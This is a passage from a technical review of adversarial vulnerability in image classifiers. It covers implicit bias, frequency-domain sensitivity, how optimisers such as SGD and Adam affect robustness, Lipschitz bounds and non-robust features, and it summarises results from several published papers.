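The theorem applies only when the training examples are few and nearly orthogonal (at most 1,024 for d = 3,072, even if exactly orthogonal), and it covers attacks only on those examples. In experiments, the same perturbation also changed almost all predicted labels in training sets much larger than the input dimension. *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (Frei, Vardi and colleagues, 2023) extends the theory to new inputs and to training sets of any size above a minimum. Its data form clusters with Gaussian noise in every direction, so no component is free. Gradient flow still converges to networks that are accurate but fragile, although robust two-layer networks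 exist for the same data.

The clusters have to be few and well separated. When d = 3,072, the cluster centres are exactly orthogonal and the cluster radius is about 1, the conditions allow nine clusters. Their centres are then 78 apart, so the clusters are far more clearly separated than one would expect of photographs.

Min and Vidal (2024), in *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?*, argue that a different activation function can reverse this bias toward fragile networks. They consider K clusters whose centres have length 1 and are at right angles to each other. When noise is low, a classifier that uses only the two class averages fails at an attack size of about 1/√K, while one with a separate neuron for each centre can withstand attacks of size up to nearly √2/2. The second limit is close to the best possible because √2/2 is half the distance between two centres. For K = 100,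 the two limits are about 0.10 and 0.71.

Their activation raises the ReLU output to a power p and divides it by the length of the neuron's weight vector raised to the power p − 1. For an input of length 1, this multiplies the ordinary ReLU output by cos^(p−1) of the angle between the input and the weights. If each class has 50 clusters, the cosine between a cluster centre and its class average is 0.14. With p = 3, a neuron aligned with the average responds to a centre only 2 per cent as strongly as an ordinary ReLU neuron. A neuron aligned with a single centre still responds to that centre at full strength, which encourages training to produce such neurons.

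The activation also affects free weights. Dividing by the length of w adds a multiple of w to the gradient, so the orthogonal part no longer stays fixed. It shrinks when an example raises the neuron's response and grows when an example lowers it.

The robustness limits are theorems about classifiers that Min and Vidal construct by hand. They conjecture that gradient flow finds the robust classifier, and support this with a partial analysis and experiments, although Smorodinsky and colleagues cite the paper as having proved it. The conjecture assumes small initial weights, a wide network and p of at least 3 but not too large, since very high powers make almost all responses and slopes vanish. In tests on real datasets, networks with the new activation were much more robust than ReLU networks.

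### Convolution and sparsity in frequency

Architecture can also influence which frequencies a network uses. A convolutional layer slides a filter (a small grid of weights) across the image and computes a weighted sum at each position. If the filter is as wide as the image and wraps around at the edges, the layer multiplies each Fourier component by its own number. In a linear network with L layers of this kind, counting the output layer, the overall weight at each frequency is the product of L numbers, one per layer.

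The cheapest way to build a product of size |w| is to make all L factors equal in size, at |w|^(1/L). Their squares then add up to L|w|^(2/L). Gradient descent on separable data favours small squared weights for a given margin, so it favours a small value of

Σ |w(f)|^(2/L), summed over the frequencies f.

With one layer, the quantity minimized is the sum of the squared weights, and with two it is the sum of their absolute values, which favours sparse weights. For example, suppose a training signal has frequency components (2, 1) and the output has to be 1. The one-layer solution has weights (0.4, 0.2), while the two-layer solution has weights (0.5, 0) and ignores the weaker frequency.

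Gunasekar and colleagues proved this result for the exponential loss. For more than two layers, they showed only that the weights approach a point satisfying the first-order conditions. Faghri and colleagues add that a two-layer network of this kind tolerates attacks as well as possible when the limit is on the size of the attack's largest Fourier component.

The sum treats all frequencies alike, so it doesn't favor high ones. Training doesn't correct a free frequency either, because the gradient for each factor is proportional to the signal's component at that frequency, which is zero. The factors therefore keep their initial values, and their product's share of the overall weights approaches zero as the others grow.

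### Small filters and high-frequency attacks

Practical networks use filters only a few pixels wide, and such filters cannot respond to just a narrow band of frequencies. The response of a filter with k weights on a row of d pixels is a polynomial of degree at most k − 1, so it can be zero at no more than k − 1 of the d frequencies. A three-pixel filter on a row of 32 pixels therefore responds to at least 30 of the 32 frequencies.

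Ortega Caro, Ju and colleagues (2020) argue in *Local Convolutions Cause an Implicit Bias towards High Frequency Adversarial Examples* that this spreading pushes small-filter networks towards high frequencies. But a broad response can still be mostly low-frequency. For example, a filter that averages three neighbouring pixels has only 8 per cent of its energy in the upper half of the frequency range. The final fully connected layer can also suppress frequencies that the filters let through. Mathematically, small filters make high frequencies available, but experiments are needed to find out whether training uses them.

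Ortega Caro and colleagues trained four types of network on CIFAR-10, with one or three hidden layers and with or without ReLU activations. They computed the average spectrum of successful attacks on each. Attacks on small-filter networks contained the most high-frequency energy, especially with three hidden layers. Attacks on locally connected networks, which also look at small patches but use different weights at each position, contained much less. Small filters therefore had this effect only when the network shared them across positions.

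Full-width filters produced sparse attack spectra, as the theory for linear networks suggests. In linear networks with three hidden layers, attacks had an l2 length of 17.1 on the full-width model and 20.8 on the fully connected one, but the l1 norms of their spectra were further apart, at 265 and 504. The pattern was similar on CIFAR-100. The architectures did not differ on MNIST, which has little useful high-frequency information, so the bias depends on the data as well as the filters.

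In a second experiment, Ortega Caro and colleagues tested what the networks could learn by adding a faint signal to every training and test image. The signal revealed the image's class and occupied only a low, medium or high frequency band. The table gives test accuracy for linear networks with three hidden layers. Without the signal, comparable networks scored between 35 and 41 per cent.

| Architecture | Low band | Medium band | High band |
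|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 100.0% | 46.4% | 41.2% |
| Full-width filters | 100.0% | 39.8% | 41.0% |
| Locally connected | 100.0% | 47.4% | 54.7% |
| Small filters | 100.0% | 94.2% | 98.5% |

The fully connected network can represent any linear function of the image, so it could have used the high-frequency signal but did not learn to. That signal was a thousand times weaker than the low-frequency one, because photographs have less energy at high frequencies. Small filters evidently make such weak signals much easier to learn. But these signals predict the label, so they are non-robust features, and the experiment does not measure what happens to the weights of free components.

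Vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and process them mostly without convolution, fit the same pattern. At about 80 per cent test accuracy, attacks on them had more low-frequency energy than attacks on ResNet18, a standard convolutional network. Smaller patches moved the attacks towards higher frequencies. The first layer of a vision transformer applies the same weights to every patch, much as a convolution does. Giving each patch its own weights moved the attacks back towards lower frequencies.

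Despite these changes, the l∞ attack succeeded on at least 99.7 per cent of test images for every architecture, including the transformers. Because this attack budget defeats every model, the success rates do not show which models are more robust, but they do show that avoiding small filters is not enough to prevent attacks.

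## Frequency tests on trained image classifiers

An image classifier has no single weight for each frequency, so researchers change the frequencies in the images, before or after training, and measure how accuracy changes. Ma and colleagues did both. They tested whether a classifier can do without some of the frequencies in photographs, then whether networks trained with different optimisers react differently to noise at particular frequencies.

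### Training without some of the frequencies

Ma and colleagues trained networks on filtered images and tested them on unfiltered ones. One filter set the smallest DCT components of each image to zero. The other removed the highest frequencies, the same ones in every image. Accuracy on unfiltered images stayed high even when either filter removed more than half of the components.

The energy filter selects different components in each image, so the training set as a whole may still contain every frequency. The low-pass filter removes the same frequencies from every image, which makes it the cleaner test.

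In *Hold me tight! Influence of discriminative features on deep network boundaries* (2020), Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues ran a similar test on CIFAR-10. They kept only the lowest-frequency 16 × 16 block of each image's 32 × 32 DCT components, a quarter of the total. They also tested the opposite case, in which networks trained on complete images were shown filtered ones.

| Network | Complete images in training and test | Filtered in training, complete in test | Complete in training, filtered in test |
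|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 89.39% | 85.16% | 61.40% |
| ResNet-18 | 90.05% | 85.47% | 46.99% |
| DenseNet-121 | 93.03% | 89.67% | 27.45% |

Yin and colleagues removed most of the Fourier components from both the training and the test images, and accuracy fell by about four to five points. On CIFAR-10, a network that received 22 per cent of the components scored 92.4 per cent, compared with 96.3 per cent with unfiltered images. On ImageNet, a network that received about 4 per cent of them scored 70.8 per cent, compared with 76.2 per cent.

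These frequencies are therefore largely dispensable, but they still hold some energy. At the slope of 2.70 fitted to CIFAR-10's power spectrum, the weaker half of the components would hold roughly 2 per cent of the energy outside the flat pattern. In the linear analysis of Ma and colleagues, by contrast, an "irrelevant" frequency has exactly zero variance.

The last column of the table is a bigger problem for treating the two as equivalent. Networks trained on complete images lose between 28 and 66 points when the high frequencies are removed, so their predictions depend on those frequencies. Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo (2023) report the same dependence for a ResNet50 in *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models*. Its accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 94.9 to 78.1 per cent when the test images kept about 37 per cent of their Fourier components, and to 24.9 per cent when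 they kept 15 per cent. On photographs from 25 ImageNet classes, accuracy fell only from 84.6 to 77.2 per cent when the images kept about 9 per cent of their components.

In a linear model, removing component i from an input takes wᵢxᵢ out of the output. If the component is free, xᵢ was zero already and nothing changes. If it is weakly constrained and has a useless weight, removing it takes out a little noise, which should help if anything. Neither case would produce losses like these. The more natural reading is that the networks were using the high frequencies to recognise the images. (This is not quite certain, because a filtered image is unlike anything in the training set, and that alone can upset a non-linear network.)

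A frequency can be informative but dispensable if other frequencies carry the same information. Yin and colleagues trained and tested ImageNet networks on images with the low frequencies removed, leaving detail that people could barely see. The networks still exceeded 50 per cent accuracy, whereas a free component could not support accuracy above chance.

The filtering test does provide some evidence about free components. For a network trained on low-pass images, the removed frequencies are free, and the unfiltered test images contain them in natural amounts. Accuracy held up, so any response the network had at those frequencies was too weak for natural amounts to do much damage, though an attacker could add larger amounts or choose them more carefully.

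### Three optimisers on seven datasets

Ma and colleagues next compared SGD, Adam and RMSProp on complete images. They used a small convolutional network for MNIST and FashionMNIST (pictures of clothing), and an 18-layer residual network for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, SVHN (house numbers), Caltech101 and Imagenette. They trained each combination of optimiser and dataset three times, for 200 passes through the data (epochs) each time. They used no weight decay (a penalty that pulls weights towards zero), no batch normalisation (which rescales a layer's outputs during training) and no augmentation beyond random flips. They chose each optimiser's learning rate by accuracy on validation images.

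They then tested every network at three strengths of Gaussian noise, three l2 budgets and three l∞ budgets. The table gives results for the middle value of each. Each cell lists accuracy in per cent for SGD, Adam and RMSProp, in that order.

| Dataset | Unmodified | Gaussian noise | l2 attack | l∞ attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 98.7 / 99.1 / 98.9 | 97.9 / 96.8 / 97.0 | 87.3 / 86.0 / 83.0 | 71.9 / 52.9 / 50.0 |
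| FashionMNIST | 91.2 / 91.0 / 91.2 | 87.8 / 85.0 / 85.2 | 24.3 / 6.0 / 15.9 | 22.3 / 5.3 / 16.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | 90.2 / 90.7 / 90.5 | 74.1 / 67.5 / 70.0 | 37.6 / 29.6 / 25.5 | 21.3 / 13.9 / 14.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | 59.8 / 61.1 / 60.4 | 46.3 / 31.5 / 36.4 | 12.9 / 7.1 / 10.5 | 5.6 / 2.5 / 3.5 |
| SVHN | 96.1 / 96.5 / 96.4 | 94.5 / 94.0 / 94.1 | 63.6 / 57.8 / 57.9 | 49.8 / 47.5 / 46.3 |
| Caltech101 | 70.8 / 72.3 / 73.8 | 57.7 / 19.9 / 51.3 | 47.0 / 44.5 / 11.3 | 27.9 / 22.0 / 1.9 |
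| Imagenette | 89.4 / 89.8 / 89.8 | 67.2 / 29.1 / 28.3 | 44.1 / 31.5 / 30.3 | 14.3 / 6.2 / 6.2 |

SGD has the highest accuracy in every perturbed column here, though its lead ranges from less than one point on SVHN with noise to almost 40 points on Imagenette. The two adaptive optimisers also differ a lot in robustness. On Caltech101, Adam is far less accurate than RMSProp under noise but far more accurate under attack.

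Ma and colleagues describe the SGD models as the most robust against all three types of perturbation on every dataset. Their full results contain four exceptions among 63 comparisons of ordinary accuracy, all at the weakest setting:

- MNIST with noise of variance 0.01, where Adam scored 98.86 per cent, RMSProp 98.70 and SGD 98.59
- SVHN with noise of variance 0.001, where Adam scored 96.03, RMSProp 95.91 and SGD 95.68
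- CIFAR-100 under an l2 budget of 0.1, where RMSProp scored 28.90 and SGD 28.47
- Caltech101 with noise of variance 0.01, where RMSProp scored 69.38 and SGD 68.13.

In all four cases, the other optimiser's lead was larger on unmodified images. SGD still lost the fewest points, although the difference is at most 0.2 points on MNIST, SVHN and CIFAR-100. The exceptions refute the claim as stated, but the general pattern mostly holds.

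That pattern mostly held under several variations. Adding momentum to SGD made little difference on most datasets, though on Imagenette it raised accuracy under an l2 perturbation budget of 1 from 44.1 to 49.2 per cent. Momentum therefore does not explain why Adam, which also averages past gradients, is less robust.

With batch normalisation, networks trained with SGD usually remained more robust than the others, with a few small exceptions, but all the networks generally became less robust. On CIFAR-10 with noise of variance 0.005, batch normalisation lowered the accuracy of the SGD-trained network from 74.1 to 55.2 per cent, whereas switching from SGD to Adam without batch normalisation lowered it by only 6.6 points. The choice of optimiser is therefore not always the largest influence on robustness.

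The transformer check is weaker evidence. Ma and colleagues took a vision transformer that others had pretrained on ImageNet with Adam, froze its body and trained only the final part on Imagenette, using SGD, Adam or RMSProp. At noise variance 0.1, SGD scored 91.3 per cent, Adam 88.6 and RMSProp 89.9. But at variance 0.01 SGD was slightly behind both, and an l2 attack of size 0.5 left all three between 5 and 6.2 per cent. Every version had the same body, so the differences can come only from how the final part used its features, not from the weights that first process the image's frequencies.

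Results were more consistent on audio. On Speech Commands, a set of short spoken words, models trained with SGD were the most accurate under all nine perturbations, while accuracy on clean recordings was about 85 per cent for each optimiser. At an l2 budget of 0.01, accuracy was 70.0 per cent with SGD, 60.7 with Adam and 59.6 with RMSProp. However, the audio runs used an initial learning rate of 0.1 for all three optimisers, whereas the image runs used selected rates of 0.001 or less for the adaptive optimisers.

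These experiments compare tuned training recipes rather than update rules in isolation. They also omit weight decay, which shrinks free weights along with all the others. A network trained with weight decay and heavy augmentation might show a smaller gap between optimisers, or a different ranking.

### Noise in one frequency band at a time

To test whether the robustness gap between optimisers is related to frequency, Ma and colleagues sorted the DCT components by their distance from the flat pattern and divided them into ten equal bands. They then drew Gaussian noise, kept only the part in one band, transformed it back into pixels and added it to a test image. Because the bands contain the same number of components, the noise has the same expected energy in each. They drew ten samples of noise for each image and measured the average fall in accuracy.

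In a linear model, this test would measure the weights almost directly. Noise of variance s² in each component of a band increases the output variance by s² times the sum of the band's squared weights. If models trained with two different optimisers had the same useful weights and differed only in the free ones, noise would harm both models equally in the useful bands but unequally in the free bands.

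Broadly, noise in the lowest frequency band did similar damage whichever optimiser had trained the network. In higher bands, the damage to SGD networks fell quickly towards zero as the frequency rose, while Adam and RMSProp networks stayed sensitive. On CIFAR-100, the Adam and RMSProp networks were highly vulnerable to noise in bands 5 to 7, on a scale of 0 to 9.

This is the paper's best evidence that the robustness gap is related to frequency, but it does not establish that *free* frequencies are involved. Networks trained on complete CIFAR-10 images rely on high frequencies, and CIFAR-100 images, which are the same size, behave similarly. On CIFAR-100, the accuracy of Krishnamachari and colleagues' ResNet50 fell from 76.2 to 49.7 per cent when the test images lost the upper part of their spectrum. Noise in bands 5 to 7 may therefore be corrupting information that the network uses. If Adam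 networks rely on that information more than SGD networks do, the curves would separate in the same way without any free weights.

Ma and colleagues themselves write that adaptive-method models "utilize the statistics in the irrelevant frequency". That description fits a non-robust feature better than a free component, which has no statistics to use. Deleting the sensitive bands from the test images, instead of adding noise to them, could distinguish the two. Accuracy should drop if the network uses those bands, but not if it only has leftover weights there.

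Noise that barely alters a photograph's lowest frequency band can overwhelm its highest one. Adding equal noise to each band is the right way to measure weights and to compare two networks in the same band, but it doesn't show which bands would matter most if the noise were proportional to each band's original content.

### Bounds on how much a network can amplify a change

For a linear model, the length of the weight vector limits how far a perturbation can move the output. The corresponding quantity for a network is its Lipschitz constant, the largest ratio of a change in output to the change in input that caused it. Computing it exactly is impractical for large networks, but an upper bound is easy to derive. One layer with weight matrix W and ReLU activations satisfies

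‖ReLU(W(x + Δx)) − ReLU(Wx)‖ ≤ ‖WΔx‖ ≤ ‖W‖ · ‖Δx‖,

because ReLU never moves two numbers further apart. Here ‖W‖ is the most that W can stretch a vector. The next layer can stretch the result again, so the product of the layers' constants bounds the whole network. Two layers that can each triple a change can together increase it at most ninefold.

Ma and colleagues computed this product for each network in their main comparison and set it beside the average of the network's accuracies under Gaussian noise and each of the two types of attack. Each cell again lists SGD, Adam and RMSProp. For CIFAR-100 and Caltech101, an answer counts as right if the correct class is among the network's five best guesses.

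| Dataset | Upper bound | Average accuracy when perturbed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 3.80 / 5.75 / 6.21 | 78.0 / 65.6 / 63.5 |
| FashionMNIST | 3.83 / 8.12 / 5.11 | 78.0 / 67.6 / 71.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | 26.81 / 28.70 / 37.75 | 63.2 / 57.7 / 56.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | 40.41 / 41.87 / 41.71 | 55.7 / 45.3 / 47.6 |
| SVHN | 22.65 / 30.45 / 28.31 | 69.1 / 65.6 / 65.4 |
| Caltech101 | 18.53 / 26.20 / 45.84 | 71.4 / 55.0 / 53.2 |
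| Imagenette | 23.99 / 28.55 / 27.11 | 67.6 / 58.9 / 58.0 |

SGD has the smallest bound and the highest accuracy on all seven datasets. Between Adam and RMSProp, the optimizer with the smaller bound is also more robust on every dataset except SVHN and Imagenette. The size of the difference in bounds corresponds less closely to the size of the difference in accuracy. On CIFAR-100, Adam's bound is 4 per cent higher than SGD's and its accuracy is ten points lower. On SVHN, its bound is 34 per cent higher, but its accuracy is only 3.5 points lower.

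A Lipschitz constant depends on the scale of the output. Doubling every weight in a final linear layer without biases doubles the bound but changes no predicted label, since the gaps between class scores also double. Robustness depends on those gaps relative to the Lipschitz constant, and the table gives only the bound. The bound also doesn't show which frequency components have large weights. Large weights on useful components would raise it just as much as large weights on free ones, so the result supports the link between weight size and fragility but not the explanation that the extra weight sits on free components.

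### Heat maps and gradients

Yin and colleagues measured sensitivity at individual frequencies instead of in ten broad bands. They took a Fourier wave with an l2 norm of 1, multiplied it by a fixed length and a random sign, and added it to the test images, treating each colour channel separately. They repeated this for every wave and plotted the results as a Fourier heat map, where each point's colour shows the error rate for one wave and the lowest frequencies are in the centre.

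The CIFAR-10 test used waves of norm 4 and 1,000 test images. An ordinarily trained network made many errors at all but the lowest frequencies. The pattern was similar on ImageNet with waves of norm 15.7. Some of these single waves reduced accuracy to below 30 per cent, and waves of norm 24 could reduce it to below 10 per cent, although people could still recognise the pictures.

These changes are large. In a 32 × 32 colour channel, length 4 means a typical change of 0.125 per pixel on a scale from 0 to 1, while the l2 budgets that Ma and colleagues used for CIFAR-10 were only 0.1 to 0.3. A heat map therefore shows how the network responds to amounts of a frequency that no photograph contains. It is suitable for finding a response at a free component but, like the band test, it does not show whether sensitivity there had any benefit.

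Krishnamachari and colleagues avoid choosing a length by using the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, which gives the effect of a very small change to each pixel. To convert it to frequencies, they prove that it is enough to take the Fourier transform of the gradient itself. The DCT version shows why. Since x = Cᵀx̃, the chain rule gives

∇ₓ̃ L = C ∇ₓ L,

so the gradient changes coordinates exactly as the image does. They square the size of each frequency component of the gradient, add up the values at each distance from the zero frequency, and divide by the total without the zero frequency. The model's Fourier sensitivity is the average of these shares over many images.

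For a linear model, the gradient of the loss is a multiple of the weights, so each frequency's share is its squared weight divided by the sum of all the squared frequency weights. In the three-pixel example, signGD left the free alternating pattern with a weight of −4.30. This weight would show up in the measure as a share of about 16 per cent, compared with almost zero after gradient descent.

Krishnamachari and colleagues found that image classifiers' sensitivity to different frequencies varied with the dataset and the architecture. Ordinary CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 networks were most sensitive to high frequencies and SVHN networks to low ones, while ImageNet networks were sensitive to a wide range, with a peak in the middle. InceptionV3 was more sensitive to low frequencies, while a vision transformer was sensitive to middle and high ones.

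The shares describe how sensitivity is distributed across frequencies, not its total amount, so one network could be ten times more fragile than another and have the same profile. The number of Fourier components at a given distance from the centre of the spectrum increases with that distance, up to the edge of the largest circle that fits in the spectrum. A gradient with equal power at every component would therefore appear to favour fairly high frequencies. This does not bias comparisons between networks on images of the same size.

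### Distances to the boundary along DCT directions

Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues asked how far an image has to move, using only certain frequencies, before its predicted label changes. They call the length of the shortest such change the margin in that set of directions. For a linear classifier with two classes, it is

|⟨w, x⟩| / ‖w_S‖,

where w_S is the part of the weights in the chosen directions. If that part is zero, no change in those directions can alter the label and the margin is infinite. Suppose the three-pixel model classifies by the sign of its output. For a typical output of 0.71, the margin along the free pattern is about 35 after gradient descent and 0.16 after signGD.

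The networks' margins were estimated with DeepFool, an attack that repeatedly approximates the decision boundary by a flat surface and moves towards it. The attack was restricted to blocks of neighbouring DCT patterns, from low to high frequencies. MNIST and ImageNet networks had small margins at low frequencies and large ones at high frequencies. Margins were much more even on CIFAR-10, which is consistent with the large accuracy losses of CIFAR-10 networks on filtered images.

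The ImageNet result and the heat map of Yin and colleagues seem to conflict because they cover different ranges of frequencies. The heat map, in which perturbations at all but the lowest frequencies were harmful, covers only the central 63 × 63 part of the spectrum. That part stops at 31 cycles across an image that can hold 112, which is in the lower third of the range that the margins cover. The sensitivity profile of Krishnamachari and colleagues, which peaks at middle frequencies and tapers off at the highest, is compatible with both.

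To test whether the data or the architecture determined the margins, Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues reversed the order of the DCT components in every image, which put coarse structure at high frequencies and fine detail at low ones. Networks still learned well from the reversed images, with a ResNet-50 reaching 68.1 per cent accuracy on reversed ImageNet, against 76.2 on the original. On both MNIST and ImageNet, the small margins moved to the high frequencies along with the informative content, although the new pattern was not an exact mirror image. These architectures are therefore not inherently sensitive to high-frequency perturbations.

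### Are networks insensitive where the data do not discriminate?

Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues argue that networks create boundaries only along directions that help distinguish the classes, and are approximately insensitive to other directions. If so, free components should be harmless in practice, and the mechanism in the linear model would have little to do with real classifiers.

The first test used artificial data with 100 dimensions. The label determined the position along one direction, and the other 99 directions contained only Gaussian noise of variance 1. A network with ten hidden layers, trained with SGD and no explicit regularisation, had a median margin of 2.5 along the informative direction. An attack restricted to the 99 noise directions needed a perturbation with a median length of 12.4, longer than a typical noise vector (about 10).

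The network was fairly insensitive to the noise, but the training data constrained the noise directions. They had plenty of energy, so any large weight on them would have caused errors during training. Even then, some sensitivity remained. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues show the same finite-sample effect for a linear classifier trained by one gradient step from zero, where the squared weight left on noise directions, relative to that on the informative one, shrinks in proportion to 1/N for N training examples.

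Another artificial dataset does include a free direction. The classes alternate like stripes along one direction and are separated by a small step ε along another. When ε was below 0.2, the network used the stripes and was almost insensitive to the step, although a straight boundary across the step would have separated the classes perfectly. When ε was above 0.5, the network used the step instead. One of the illustrated networks was trained with ε = 0, so the data had no energy in the step direction. SGD without weight decay still produced a network that barely responded to changes in that direction.

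This counts against the idea that any free direction becomes a serious weakness, but the test was mild because only one direction in 100 was free. With half the neurons active, the leftover gradient would be only about 0.07 by Melamed and colleagues' estimate for two-layer networks.

The low-pass CIFAR-10 networks are harder for the mechanism to explain. Three quarters of the DCT components had no energy in their training data, so the standard loss did not constrain how the networks responded to those components. Yet the networks had large margins there. In the highest-frequency block, 95 per cent of test images needed a perturbation longer than 5.05 to change the predicted label, whereas attacks on ordinary CIFAR-10 networks succeed with perturbations of 0.1 to 0.3.

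Weight decay could account for this. The networks were trained with weight decay of 0.0005, momentum of 0.9 and a learning rate that rose to 0.21 and fell again over 50 epochs. In a linear model, those settings would shrink a free weight to about e⁻¹⁰, or 0.00005, of its initial value by the end of training. Ma and colleagues used no weight decay in their runs, so their free weights would not have shrunk this way.

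Another experiment is harder to explain this way. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues trained a network on a mixture of low-pass and high-pass CIFAR-10 images until it classified 57.3 per cent of the high-pass test images correctly. They then trained it for 30 more epochs on low-pass images alone. Accuracy on high-pass images fell to 10.0 per cent, which is chance level, and the margins at high frequencies became large. When they put the high-pass images back in the training set, accuracy recovered to 59.1 per cent.

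In the linear model, gradient descent would not have changed the high-frequency weights during the middle stage. Weight decay would have reduced them, but about a quarter of each weight would have survived, given the learning rate used here and the batch size and decay of the other runs. That seems too much to remain after such a complete loss. The network's small filters respond to almost every frequency, which is probably why training on low frequencies also changes the response to high ones. The free components of a convolutional network are much less independent than those of a linear model, and they do not simply keep their old values.

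All of the CIFAR-10 margin experiments used SGD, and their results agree with Ma and colleagues' finding that networks trained with SGD are insensitive to high-frequency noise. The linear theory predicts sensitivity mainly for Adam and similar methods. A direct test would be to train a network with Adam and no weight decay on low-pass images, then measure its margins at the removed frequencies. Large margins would be strong evidence against the mechanism. Small margins would be hard to attribute to non-robust features, because the training images would contain nothing at those frequencies for the network to use.

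## Which frequencies non-robust features occupy

A network may be sensitive to a frequency band because it learned to use that band, or because training never constrained its response there. Noise in the band lowers accuracy in both cases. To tell them apart, we need to know whether the pattern that changes the network's output also predicts the label on ordinary images.

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) define a feature as any function f of the input, scaled to have mean zero and variance one over the data. With labels y of +1 and −1, a feature is useful if the average of y·f(x) is positive. It is robust if this average stays positive after an adversary changes every input to make y·f(x) as small as possible. A non-robust feature is useful but not robust.

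These definitions are easy to apply to one frequency component with standard deviation σ and correlation ρ with the label. The scaled feature is the component divided by σ, so the average of y·f(x) is ρ. An l2 perturbation of length ε can lower it by ε/σ. The component is therefore a non-robust feature if

0 < ρ < ε/σ.

Since ρ cannot exceed 1, a component with σ = 0.005 is non-robust at ε = 0.01 even if it predicts the label perfectly. In photographs, high frequencies have the smallest σ, so useful features at those frequencies are more likely to be non-robust. But the rule also applies to weighted sums of components, and 100 weak components that are each non-robust can together form a robust feature. A free component has σ = 0, so it cannot be a feature in this sense.

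### Learning from images with the wrong labels

Ilyas and colleagues tested whether attacks exploit useful features by training new networks on attacked images. For each training image, they chose a target class, added a small perturbation that made an ordinary network predict that class, and relabeled the image as that class. An image that still looks like a dog to a person might therefore be labeled "cat". They then trained a new network on these images and tested it on unmodified images with correct labels.

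| Training images | CIFAR-10 | Nine-class version of ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed, with random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed, with one fixed target for each original class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would score about 10 or 11 per cent. With fixed targets, the visible content is misleading, because if every dog has the label "cat", a network that learns what dogs look like will call test dogs cats. The correct answers have to come from patterns in the perturbations that also occur in ordinary images and predict the same class there.

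A free component could not produce this result. If the perturbations added a pattern at a frequency that ordinary images lack, the new network could use it to fit the training labels perfectly. But the test images would not contain the pattern, so learning it would not help the network classify them. Ilyas and colleagues make the same point about any feature that is useless on the original data.

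The experiment proves that attacks contain useful features, but not that those features cause most of the change in the classifier's output. The three-pixel model with weights (5, 10, 100), which classifies by the sign of its output, is a counterexample. The l2 attack moves along the weights, so the free pattern accounts for 98.8 per cent of both the attack's energy and the change in output. A new linear classifier can then be trained from zero weights on the attacked signals with random target labels, using a loss that rewards only correlation between output and label. With enough data, its first gradient descent step is proportional to (5, 10, 100). On ordinary signals the 100 multiplies zero, and the other two weights classify every signal correctly.

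The new classifier is perfectly accurate, although the attack worked almost entirely through a free component. Its accuracy also depends on the training method. Training it to convergence with squared error would put all its weight on the free pattern, which matches the new labels exactly, and make it useless on ordinary signals. The accuracies in the table therefore do not measure how much of an attack's effect comes from useful features.

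*Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, a published exchange about the paper, concerns networks that learn from images another model has mislabelled. Ilyas and colleagues reply that the first model's features pass to the second in this case too. For example, a model that associates green backgrounds with frogs may label a horse on grass as a frog. A new model trained on that label learns the same association, which helps it recognise real frogs.

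### Fine detail that predicts the label

The first attempts to locate such features in the spectrum concentrated on CIFAR-10. *High-frequency Component Helps Explain the Generalization of Convolutional Neural Networks* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2019) splits images into low and high Fourier frequencies. It shows eight test images that a network recognised from the high frequencies alone, which people can barely see. The network misclassified the low-frequency versions, which look almost like the originals. Because these eight images were selected, they show that this can happen but not that it is typical.

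They also trained networks on only one part of the spectrum and tested them on complete images.

| Radius of the split | Trained on frequencies below it | Trained on frequencies above it |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 61.7% | 20.0% |
| 8 | 71.5% | 9.2% |
| 12 | 75.2% | 10.0% |
| 16 | 77.1% | 12.8% |

Wang, Wu and colleagues conclude that low frequencies generalise much better. But Yin and colleagues, and Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues, found that networks can score above 50 per cent when both the training and the test images are high-pass. In the experiment by Wang, Wu and colleagues, the test images also contained low frequencies, which training had left unconstrained and which are far stronger than anything in the training images. In a linear model, leftover weights on those frequencies would dominate the output. Unconstrained components may therefore have caused the scores near 10 per cent without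 any adversary, although a non-linear network can fail on unfamiliar images for other reasons.

The same paper found that networks trained with SGD picked up more high-frequency content than those trained with Adam, RMSProp and two similar methods. This seems to contradict the band-noise tests of Ma and colleagues, but the paper measures how well a network predicts from fine detail, whereas those tests measure how much noise in that detail disturbs it. If SGD networks use more of the detail and still tolerate more noise, useful features would be a poor explanation for Adam's extra sensitivity. The optimiser comparison is weak evidence for this, because it apparently kept a learning rate of 0.0001 that suited Adam.

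Wang, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Frequency-Based Explanation for Robust CNN*, used a method from Ilyas and colleagues to find which frequencies a network's features occupy. They started with a random CIFAR-10 image and adjusted it until the network's last hidden layer responded as it did to a different image. The adjustments were mainly at middle frequencies for an ordinary network, but mainly at low frequencies for an adversarially trained network, which is one that has learned from attacked images.

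Their other arguments for the importance of high frequencies are less convincing. They prove that the l1 length of a perturbation is at least as large as its change to the zero-frequency component, and infer that an attacker who wants a small perturbation should choose high frequencies. But the same bound holds for every Fourier component, so it is no reason to prefer high frequencies. They also measure attacks by the relative change in each component. At CIFAR-10's spectral slope of 2.70, a component at 16 times the frequency is about 42 times smaller, so equal changes to both would look 42 times larger at the higher frequency. White noise, which changes all frequencies equally on average, would therefore look like a high-frequency attack.

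Non-robust features may not be separate from the shapes that people see. In *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021) suggest that many of these features respond to small parts of meaningful patterns, such as a cat's whiskers. They trained networks on perturbed images with random target labels, then tested them on images in which only the features of an adversarially trained network were useful. If non-robust features were unrelated artefacts, the networks should have scored at chance.

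On CIFAR-10, the networks scored 21 to 23 per cent. With fixed targets, which make the visible content misleading, they scored 11 to 14 per cent, only slightly above chance. On nine ImageNet classes, the fixed-target networks scored 22 to 24 per cent, about twice chance. Some non-robust features therefore occur together with robust ones, and a cut at one frequency would not separate them cleanly.

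### Attack spectra by dataset and architecture

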